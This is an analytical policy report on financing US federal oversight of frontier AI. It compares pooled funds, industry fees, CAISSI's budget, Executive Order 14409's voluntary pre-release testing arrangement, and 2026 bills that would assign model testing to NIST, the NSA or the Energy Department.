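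A fund that still has money can stop working if its legal authority expires. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) lost its authority on 12 December 2025, making nearly $200 million unavailable for new projects. FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September* explains that Senate appropriators had resisted bills to renew the fund and that the 43-day shutdown had delayed other legislation. Congress renewed the authority in early 2026, but only until 30 September.

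The House's first stopgap bill for fiscal 2027 would have let the TMF's authority to fund new projects lapse again (FedScoop, *Senate stopgap would extend TMF's new project deadline*). The Senate extended the authority to 11 December (*Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and the final law kept the extension. On 2 October, FedScoop reported four new investments worth $83 million at the State, Agriculture and Transportation Departments (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*).

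The fund can't invest at that rate for long with its current appropriations. Congress gave it $5 million for fiscal 2026, and the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027 would provide the same amount. The White House requested no new appropriation and proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of uncommitted money into the fund with OMB's approval, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The administration first suggested this model in its fiscal 2026 budget plans.

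If every agency were slow to sign contracts one year, the proposal could use money that might otherwise expire. It would also let officials move money from a purpose Congress had chosen to a computer project at another department, without asking the subcommittee that provided the money to approve each project. Agencies might not contribute to a fund that could spend their money elsewhere unless OMB pressed them to.

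### Britain's Integrated Security Fund

In Britain one ministry, the Treasury, settles departments' budgets with their ministers, usually for several years at a time. Parliament votes on the totals but almost never changes them. A government that wants a pooled fund can therefore take the money from several departments' budgets in one negotiation, without persuading separate legislative committees.

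Britain has used pooled funds for conflict prevention since 2001. The latest version, the Integrated Security Fund, began in April 2024 with about £1 billion a year. It replaced the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund and added work on threats at home, including cyber attacks. Ministers on the National Security Council set its priorities, a central unit manages the fund, and departments carry out the projects and account for their spending.

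The most useful official reviews cover its predecessors. In 2012 the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which examines British aid spending for Parliament, reviewed a pool that the foreign, defence and development departments ran together. The commission found worthwhile local projects, but also cumbersome management, no clear strategy and little ability to measure results. Having a single finance ministry had made the pool easier to create, but the three departments still had trouble managing it.

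The government replaced that pool in 2015 with the larger Conflict, Stability and Security Fund and gave the National Security Council more control. In 2017 Parliament's national security committee complained that it could not examine the new fund properly, partly because the government kept many details secret. It warned that ministers might use it as a "slush fund" for projects that were worthwhile but did not together form a strategy. A year later the aid commission praised the fund's flexibility but rated its aid spending amber-red, the second lowest of four ratings. It cited weak evidence of results and inconsistent checks on human rights risks.

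These reviews concern projects in unstable countries, where results are hard to measure under any budget system. But they suggest that a single budget negotiation solves only the problem of getting the money. The British departments could also agree to a fund more easily because one party usually controls both the government and the House of Commons, an advantage that an American President often lacks.

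### Fees for nuclear licences and drug reviews

Fees can support a single regulator as well as a pooled fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, must recover almost all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress excludes some costs, such as certain international work and preparing rules for new kinds of reactors, because no particular company should have to pay for them.

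Suppose Congress gives the NRC $900 million and doesn't require it to recover $100 million of that through fees. The NRC first charges companies by the hour for work they cause, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The hourly rate was just over $300 in fiscal 2025, with a reduced rate for developers of advanced reactors. If the hourly charges bring in $200 million, annual fees must raise the other $600 million. The annual fee for an operating reactor is more than $5 million.

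The annual fee spreads common costs across all licence holders, so companies may have to pay more when others leave. If 100 reactors share a $500 million cost, each pays $5 million. If ten close and the cost stays the same, each remaining reactor pays about $5.6 million. In 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for reactors to limit such increases.

The NRC still needs an appropriation. The Energy and Water bill sets how much the agency may spend and subtracts the expected fees, so companies cannot get a larger inspection staff by offering to pay more. The 2019 law also requires the NRC to set target dates for its reviews. If it finishes a final safety evaluation more than 180 days late, it must explain the delay to Congress.

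The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing their prescription drugs since 1992. Every five years it negotiates a new agreement with the industry and sends it to Congress, which writes the fees into law. The law sets a base amount of revenue and a formula for adjusting it each year. Application fees provide 20% of the total, and annual fees on approved drugs provide the rest.

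If the FDA needed $1.5 billion and expected the equivalent of 65 full applications, the calculation for each would be:

20% × $1.5 billion ÷ 65 = about $4.6 million.

The FDA's fee for a full drug application with clinical data was $4.68 million in fiscal 2026. A large part of the agency's fee income comes from annual fees on approved drugs. This makes its income steadier, because the number of approved drugs changes more slowly than the number of new applications.

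The FDA may collect and spend the fees only to the extent that an appropriations act allows. Congress also barred the FDA from collecting them unless its ordinary appropriation stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. This rule is meant to keep appropriators from replacing taxpayers' money with the companies' money.

In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet review targets set out in a letter that accompanies the law. For most new drugs, it aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting the application, and 90% of priority reviews within six. If the FDA misses a target, it has to report the result and faces a harder negotiation next time, but the company does not receive automatic approval or a refund.

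### Stable income and its limits

Supporters of fees argue that they make a regulator's income grow with its workload. If more companies apply for licences, the regulator can hire more reviewers without competing with unrelated programmes for money. Drug reviews became much faster after 1992. Better management and changes in the applications may have contributed, but the fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, and the FDA could hardly have met its targets without them.

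Fees give less protection when appropriations lapse. During the 43-day shutdown in 2025, the FDA used fees it had already collected to keep reviewing applications. It couldn't accept new applications that required a fee, because it had no authority to collect the new fiscal year's fees.

Fee laws can also expire. The current drug fee law runs to 30 September 2027, and in 2022 Congress renewed the previous one on its last day. The government's authority to charge chemical companies for safety reviews and the patent office's authority to set its own fees were due to end on 11 December 2026 under the Senate Appropriations Committee's stopgap text. A late renewal can make it hard to recruit specialists, who may not want a job whose funding could end in a few months.

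### Dependence on the companies that pay

Critics worry that a regulator will treat the companies that fund it as customers. The companies help negotiate the FDA's targets, and they care more about the speed of a review than about safety work after a drug goes on sale. In 1992 Congress let the FDA spend the fees only on the review process. In 2007 it directed more of the money to monitoring drugs already in use, partly in response to this criticism.

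Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff challenged some of the data, but the researchers still found a link after correcting it. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against a loss of at most 56,000 from unsafe drugs. They deliberately set the loss estimate high, but it depends on how many of the faster reviews the law caused.

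Both findings concern deadlines more than the source of the money. A reviewer with a deadline faces the same pressure whether taxpayers or drug companies pay her salary. Congress could adopt either fees or deadlines without the other, although companies would be less willing to support a fee that didn't bring them faster service.

The NRC's experience also suggests that regulators can be lenient for reasons other than fees. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant delay an inspection largely to reduce the owner's costs. The owner had to pay the annual fee whether or not the plant was running, so the NRC would not have lost that money by closing it.

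A regulator is more vulnerable to pressure from the companies that fund it if they can refuse to pay, choose another regulator or withdraw from a voluntary programme. A compulsory fee set by law avoids much of this risk, and a flat annual charge gives the regulator little reason to favour approval. Fees can still burden small companies, which is why the FDA waives the application fee for some small businesses' first drug.

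### What Congress gives up

Legislators who oppose pooled funds and industry fees usually fear that Congress will no longer decide each year how much an agency may spend. Congress keeps most of that control over CFIUS, nuclear and drug fees by appropriating the money every year. As a result, late appropriations and government shutdowns can still interrupt the work these fees fund.

Congress lets some financial regulators spend money without an annual appropriation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself by charging those banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. The court held that the Constitution requires a law that identifies the source and purpose of the money, but that Congress need not renew it every year.

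Congress can give an agency a permanent source of income, but appropriators have reasons to resist. An agency that no longer needs their vote has less reason to answer their questions, and they can no longer stop a programme by not voting to fund it. Appropriators kept that power over the Global Security Contingency Fund by requiring their approval for each transfer of Defense Department money. This requirement added to delays that made the fund unattractive to the military commands it was meant to help.

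## How the present US oversight of frontier AI is paid for

In early December 2026 the United States had no pooled fund for overseeing frontier AI and charged developers no fee for it. Each agency paid for its own part, at fiscal 2026 rates under stopgap funding. CAISSI, the only one of the eight bodies whose main job is testing AI models, had by far the smallest budget.

### Three names and one budget

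The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to write testing guidelines and examine advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the office, dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and gave it more work on foreign models, particularly Chinese ones.

The latest name follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the day after the order.

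The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress allotted "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal technology spending.

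Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and a maximum for CAISI. If NIST had spent $7 million on the centre and $48 million on other AI research, it would have met both conditions. CAISI has no account of its own, and its money comes from NIST's main research account. That account held about $1.25 billion in fiscal 2026, so the centre's share was less than 1%.

### The request for fiscal 2027

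The administration wants to more than double the centre's budget. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it asks for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two senior NIST officials, gives $28 million. The difference seems to come from inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million from the $56 million that Congress provided in fiscal 2026, or by $16.05 million after allowing for higher costs.

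| What the increase would buy | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries for 34 new posts, filled for about three-quarters of the year on average | 3.71 |
| Staff benefits | 1.37 |
| Research contracts | 2.96 |
| Other services from outside government | 2.13 |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.92 |
| Equipment | 1.83 |
| Grants | 0.83 |
| Everything else | 1.30 |
| Total | 16.05 |

About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year by fiscal 2029 instead of five.

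CAISSI's increase was the only one in NIST's budget request. The request would cut the agency's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by leaving out $663 million for one-time projects sponsored by individual members of Congress. It would also cut quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and NIST's own work on cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million.

The House committee's bill provides $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, according to Gates and Szakal. That is $3.8 million less than the President requested and $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides about $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, and the committee supports NIST's AI research in general terms.

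Neither total determines how much CAISSI will get, because the centre competes for money with NIST's other laboratory work. To reverse just half the cut to quantum research without exceeding its total, the House would need $14.8 million, almost as much as CAISSI's whole increase. A separate House bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026), less than the President has requested.

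### Lost directors and unpublished tests

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

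In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress started asking why.

The dismissal and the halt in publication required no budget decision. The administration had asked Congress that spring for $5 million towards published evaluations, but stopped publishing them within a few months. Congress could provide the full $27 million and still receive no public reports. It could also require publication by law without adding money, although CAISSI would have to take staff time from other work to prepare the reports.

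The centre continued to test models, Transformer reports, but its findings seem to have had little influence. It tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model's export, but the restriction resulted mostly from a contest between the President's senior advisers and several business leaders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the department's export controls. The same Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). That is about 41 times CAISSI's current budget. The bureau can restrict a company's exports, but no agency or company is legally required to act on CAISSI's tests.

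### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also opened in November 2023, as part of Britain's science and technology ministry. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the institute. Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding, or a little under $60 million, and more than three times its staff. Exchange rates, different budget years or ways of counting computing costs could explain the difference between these estimates. On either estimate, CAISSI would have less than half the British institute's budget even if it received the $27 million requested.

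OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found. This is limited evidence about the quality of the two centres' work, because the developers decide what goes into these reports and CAISSI may have passed on findings privately. But the difference is what one would expect if the British institute had several times CAISSI's money and staff.

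The institute can't block a model's release either. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to Britain's communications intelligence agency and has a separate budget. This suggests that agencies with separate budgets can cooperate on tests when each can fund its own part. The institute also seems to have more influence within its government, perhaps because its chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister on AI.

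### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks, so those were due by 2 July or 1 August. The only cost it assigns to a named department is the cost of publishing the order, which the Defense Department must pay.

Section 2 of the order, as published by the White House, concerns defence against cyber attacks. Subsections (a) and (b) require the Defense Secretary and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's most sensitive networks, to prioritise defending their systems.

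Under subsection (c), CISA must issue binding directives to civilian agencies and expand AI-based defensive tools. It must also help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including access to frontier models where appropriate. Civilian agencies must comply with CISA's directives at their own expense, so the directives can affect budgets in nearly all the spending bills.

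Under subsection (d), Treasury is to form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The clearinghouse works with companies that volunteer. It coordinates their searches for software weaknesses so that the searches don't interfere with one another, confirms what the companies find and helps decide what to fix first.

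Subsection (e) is the only part of the order that concerns finding money. It directs OMB to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds for people developing AI tools that detect software weaknesses. OMB can use only programmes whose purposes already cover such work. Subsection (f) requires the Office of Personnel Management to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a government hiring programme.

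Section 3, on frontier models, puts Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA jointly in charge. They must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary arrangement with developers.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
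3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.
5. The developer can then release the model more widely.

The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, as they design the benchmark and the arrangement with developers. NIST's part in individual decisions is less certain. Under the order, the National Security Agency's director should consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and Defense Department officials about whether a model qualifies. NIST is not on that list, and the order never mentions CAISI.

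Under subsection (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or government approval for new models. A developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined or if 30 days was too short to identify the risks.

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order's last section makes all of this subject to the availability of appropriations.

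### Which accounts would pay

The order names no accounts, so the table lists those that normally pay for this kind of work.

| Duty | Account most likely to pay | Extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Defense and intelligence accounts that run each system | The stopgap allows up to $2.853 billion for such systems, despite its ban on new activities |
| Defend other Defense Department systems | Defense operation and maintenance | None specifically for the order |
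| Issue directives and expand defensive tools | CISA's operations and support | None; the President's earlier request would cut CISA by $707 million |
| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury's departmental offices | Treasury made no specific request for fiscal 2027 |
| Find grants for tools that detect weaknesses | Existing grant programmes | None; OMB can only redirect money |
| Recruit specialists | Office of Personnel Management for recruitment, and the hiring agencies for salaries | None specifically for the order |
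| Develop the classified benchmark | The National Security Agency's secret accounts, with CISA and Treasury paying their own staff | Not public |
| Run the voluntary access arrangement | The same three agencies, with NIST's research account paying for its advice | The $16 million request for CAISSI came before the order |
| Prosecute AI-assisted crime | Justice Department accounts for prosecutors and the FBI | None specifically for the order |

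Because the access period is only 30 days, a funding gap at any one agency could last through all of it. If CISA had another 76-day lapse like the one in early 2026, two full access periods could pass while its staff were limited to emergency work.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The order doesn't cover tests for chemical and biological dangers, so CAISI has to pay for its part of them from its existing budget. The order doesn't name the Energy Department either.

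On 5 June the President issued a national security memorandum that fills a small part of that gap. It directs the Energy, Defense and intelligence chiefs, along with the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and research.

### Cooperation from separate budgets

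An earlier group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, came closer to a general testing programme. The Biden administration set it up in November 2024, with the AI Safety Institute as chair. Its first members included the National Security Agency, CISA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and run joint exercises on dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

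TRAINS had no shared fund, and its members' money came through five spending bills. Each agency was to contribute its own specialists and equipment. A group can work this way if each member tests for something within its own mission and shares the result. But little of TRAINS's work became public, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement worked.

The 2026 order moved the leading role in cyber testing from a civilian centre with $10 million a year to the National Security Agency, which has far more money and already employs people with the necessary clearances. But Congress will find it harder to follow the spending, because most details of the agency's budget are secret.

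Joint guidance, such as the guidance on AI incidents that agencies issued in October 2026, is much cheaper because it mostly needs staff time. If four agencies each assigned two people to such a document for six weeks, and each person cost $200,000 a year, the total would be about $185,000. Each agency could pay its own employees, and if one was short of money, the others could publish without it.

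### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton's three vice chairs are Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who oversees the Defense Department's research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. The Hindustan Times lists former AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

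The group has 120 days to report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its subjects include risks to banks, energy, transport, agriculture and water supplies, and the danger of too much regulation. Under the reported charter, it would also examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government.

The group's report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, and later if they began when the White House completed the formal paperwork. The President's budget request for fiscal 2028 is also due on 1 February, and OMB will have settled most of it by then. A new programme that the group recommends may therefore have to wait for fiscal 2029, unless the White House sets money aside in advance or amends the request.

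The administration has announced no separate funding for the group. Because of the ban on joint financing, a single agency would have to pay for any staff. Clayton's intelligence office might pay for staff to work on foreign threats. It would have more trouble justifying a study of farming or consumer protection, which are other agencies' responsibilities.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The group can write a report without that authorisation. The choice of chair may matter more to CAISSI. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

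### CAISSI and the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the agency that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out such policy. A scientist who finds a serious flaw in a popular model might hesitate to pursue it if her new supervisor also wants the company to release the model quickly.

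The President can already direct the Commerce Department, and the White House removed CAISI's director months before this story appeared. The new arrangement may therefore add less political control than critics fear. But it could make that control harder for Congress to see, because White House advisers often decline to testify, while NIST's director answers questions from the committees that fund and oversee CAISI.

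Reporting to the White House doesn't itself change who pays the staff. If CAISSI's scientists continue to test models and send the White House their results, NIST can pay them from its normal appropriation. NIST could also lend a scientist to a White House office without reimbursement under the 180-day rule. It would have a legal problem if it paid employees to do White House work outside NIST's functions without such a loan. The Associated Press story doesn't establish that this has happened.

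To find out, Congress could ask NIST who assigns the centre's work, whether any employees are on loan, how they record their time, and who decides whether to make a finding public. The answers would also help the committees judge whether scientists can report bad results without political approval.

Other people told the agency that being closer to the President could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The President could tell OMB to protect the centre's funding in the fiscal 2028 request. However, the White House was seeking $27 million before it asked the centre's staff to report to it.

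White House offices could not easily pay for the centre. The House Science Committee (2026) puts the White House science office's budget at $8 million a year, which is less than CAISSI's.

### Which limits come from separate budgets

If Congress had funded all eight bodies' AI work through one bill for fiscal 2026, with the same amounts, CISA would not have lost its funding for 76 days while the others could work normally. A single subcommittee could also have compared CISA's warnings with the National Security Agency's tests and moved money between them.

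CAISI would still have had $10 million. Congress could have raised that amount within the existing structure, for example by cutting other work at NIST, as the President's request proposes. Separate spending ceilings make an increase harder, but $16 million is only about 0.02% of the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. The subcommittee could find it if its members considered the centre a high enough priority.

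A combined bill would not have kept the centre's directors in their jobs or restarted its reports, because both depended on decisions by the administration. It also would not have given CAISI legal power over developers. The Treasury clearinghouse came too late for the President's budget request, and a combined bill would not have changed that.

In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He also said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted talented people to join the government for limited tours of duty.

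In its budget request, NIST planned to pay most of its new research scientists and engineers $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Doubling the salaries of all 34 new employees would cost about $4.9 million a year before benefits, less than a third of the requested increase. But ordinary federal pay limits cap most staff at just under $200,000, so NIST could not double many of these salaries even if Congress provided the money.

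Security clearances can also delay work after an agency has hired someone. A scientist needs a clearance and a secure place to work before she can use the classified benchmark, and checks for the highest levels can take most of a year. A scientist on a two-year tour who waited eight months would spend a third of her tour without access to the benchmark. The National Security Agency is less affected because much of its staff already holds these clearances, but it competes with the same companies for people who understand frontier models.

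## Proposed designs for stronger oversight and the budget limits on each

Several bills before Congress in 2026 would give federal agencies more money or power to test frontier AI. The bills assign the work to different agencies, and few of them include a way to pay for it. Congress has five main designs to choose from:

- a larger lead agency that buys help from others
- a separate funded line for each agency under a common plan
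- a pooled fund
- a new single agency
- fees paid by developers

To compare the designs, suppose a developer gives the government access to a new model on 1 December 2026 and plans to release it after 30 days. CAISSI's evaluators spend $300,000 running the general tests and writing the report. Cyber specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA) spend $400,000 testing whether the model can break into well-defended networks. An Energy Department laboratory spends $300,000 checking whether the model reveals information about nuclear weapons. The full test costs $1 million, and the agencies expect 12 such models a year.

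The current stopgap runs out on 11 December, the eleventh day of the test. If funding then lapsed for three weeks, the shutdown would cover the remaining 19 days of the test.

### A larger lead agency

If CAISI paid for the whole test, only the Commerce, Justice and Science bill would have to provide money. CAISI would order the other two parts from the NSA and the laboratory, under the Economy Act or NIST's own authority. It would need to sign the orders before the model arrived, because negotiating them could use up much of the 30 days. Then, on 1 December, it would only have to tell its partners that the model was ready. Either partner could still delay the test by keeping its specialists on other work.

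H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), comes closest to this design. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June to put CAISSI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The centre's director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies. But the bill as introduced does not require any of them to help, so CAISSI would still have to persuade or pay them.

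The bill would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which would ease the problem of federal pay limits. Developers could decline to take part, and no government could use the information they shared to regulate them. The centre would close five years after the bill became law. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the centre would close in December 2031, with at least nine months left in the last fiscal year for which the bill recommends money.

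On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The science committee's chair, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

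The table shows what each proposed budget would leave after CAISSI had paid $12 million for 12 full tests.

| CAISSI's annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Nothing, and $2 million too little for the tests |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | $8 million |
| $27 million | President's fiscal 2027 request | $15 million |
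| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $88 million |

H.R. 9363 could obstruct the President's $27 million request. Under House and Senate rules, an authorised amount limits later appropriations, so a member could object that the request exceeds what the act allows. Congress could waive the rule, or the objection might fail because CAISSI's money is a small part of a much larger NIST account.

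Transformer estimates that CAISSI has about $15 million this year, counting a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that is spread over two years. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered and then withdrew an amendment on funding and the reimbursement of loans. The amendment may have concerned this loan. If CAISSI had to repay any of it from its own budget, it would have less money for tests.

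Passing H.R. 9363 would not raise CAISSI's stopgap funding. At the fiscal 2026 rate, the centre has about $1.97 million for 1 October to 11 December. That would pay for one full test and leave less than $1 million for everything else. If funding lapsed, CAISSI's evaluators could continue only with money from earlier years or as emergency staff. The NSA and the laboratory might be able to finish work that CAISSI had already paid for.

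In September, Senate negotiators considered letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). CAISSI's scientists would be an obvious choice for the work, but CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year would not pay for much of it. President Trump suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

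### The NSA or the Energy Department in the lead

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA the main oversight role. Developers would have to give the agency access to covered models before release. The NSA would then have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

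If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. A shutdown on 12 December could allow the release of a model that nobody had finished testing. The NSA could probably keep some reviewers working under the emergency exception, but it would also need the laboratory to finish its part on time.

The House Intelligence Committee has approved a fiscal 2027 authorisation bill that would put the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The Defense subcommittees would still decide how much money the centre received. The bill would also bar national laboratories from receiving National Intelligence Program money unless they restricted access by citizens of certain countries. If the laboratory in the example had no such restrictions, the NSA could not use money from that program to pay for the laboratory's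 help.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of overseeing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A company that refused, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

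The bill gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but authorises no money for it. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and a stopgap funding law ran to 31 March, the deadline would be 1 April. Unless the department could start earlier with money left from previous years, it would have one day to open the programme with newly appropriated money.

The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test. It doesn't specify whether a developer has complied if the department has no staff available to test the developer's model. After a shutdown on 12 December, the company in the example might not know whether it could legally release its model at the end of the month.

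*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the election. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Outside assessors with federal contracts

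A lead agency could also buy help from federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofits often run under long-term government contracts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to choose several of these centres, such as the one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

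The assessors would not depend on developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu accepts that adding them would take time and resources but considers this manageable, since they already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

Existing contracts would help the work start sooner, but Congress would still have to fund the assessors' time in the Defense bill. Defense spending acts have often limited how much work the department can buy from such centres. If the assessors needed five days to check the NSA's findings, they would use a sixth of the 30-day period. The assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the Defense Department, which contains the NSA and would pay them.

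### Separate funded lines under a common plan

In this design, each agency asks Congress for its own share of the funding. For 12 tests a year, CAISI would need $3.6 million from the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, the NSA $4.8 million from the Defense bill, and the laboratory $3.6 million from the Energy and Water bill. Six subcommittees, three in each chamber, would have to agree.

If all three agencies had their money and a common test plan, they could start on 1 December without signing any orders. Any one agency could delay the final report by finishing late. An agency with a new funding line could not use stopgap money to start the work unless Congress granted an anomaly.

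The fiscal 2026 laws show that separate funding bills don't always cause much harm. A 30-day test starting on 20 January 2026 could have lost the NSA's specialists for four days, while CAISI and the laboratory kept working.

Several proposals would create part of this design. The TEST AI Act, which five senators reintroduced in 2025, would have NIST and the Energy Department run a shared pilot programme to improve AI tests. A working group of at most ten people from government, companies and universities would guide the pilot, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2026 Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, would establish CAISI in law and create AI testing facilities for the national laboratories.

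Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared testing programme. The NSA would not help run this programme or the one in the TEST AI Act, so the cyber part of the example would need another arrangement.

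A narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, would cover only the laboratory's part. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the Energy Department would use its laboratories to test models for nuclear dangers. Companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide access.

Congress could also create separate budget lines without a common plan. If it passed H.R. 9363, the intelligence bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, three agencies would each have a legal basis for testing AI. A developer might have to prepare the same model for three sets of testers. If the NSA and the laboratory both repeated CAISSI's general tests, they would add $600,000 to the cost of testing each model, or $7.2 million a year.

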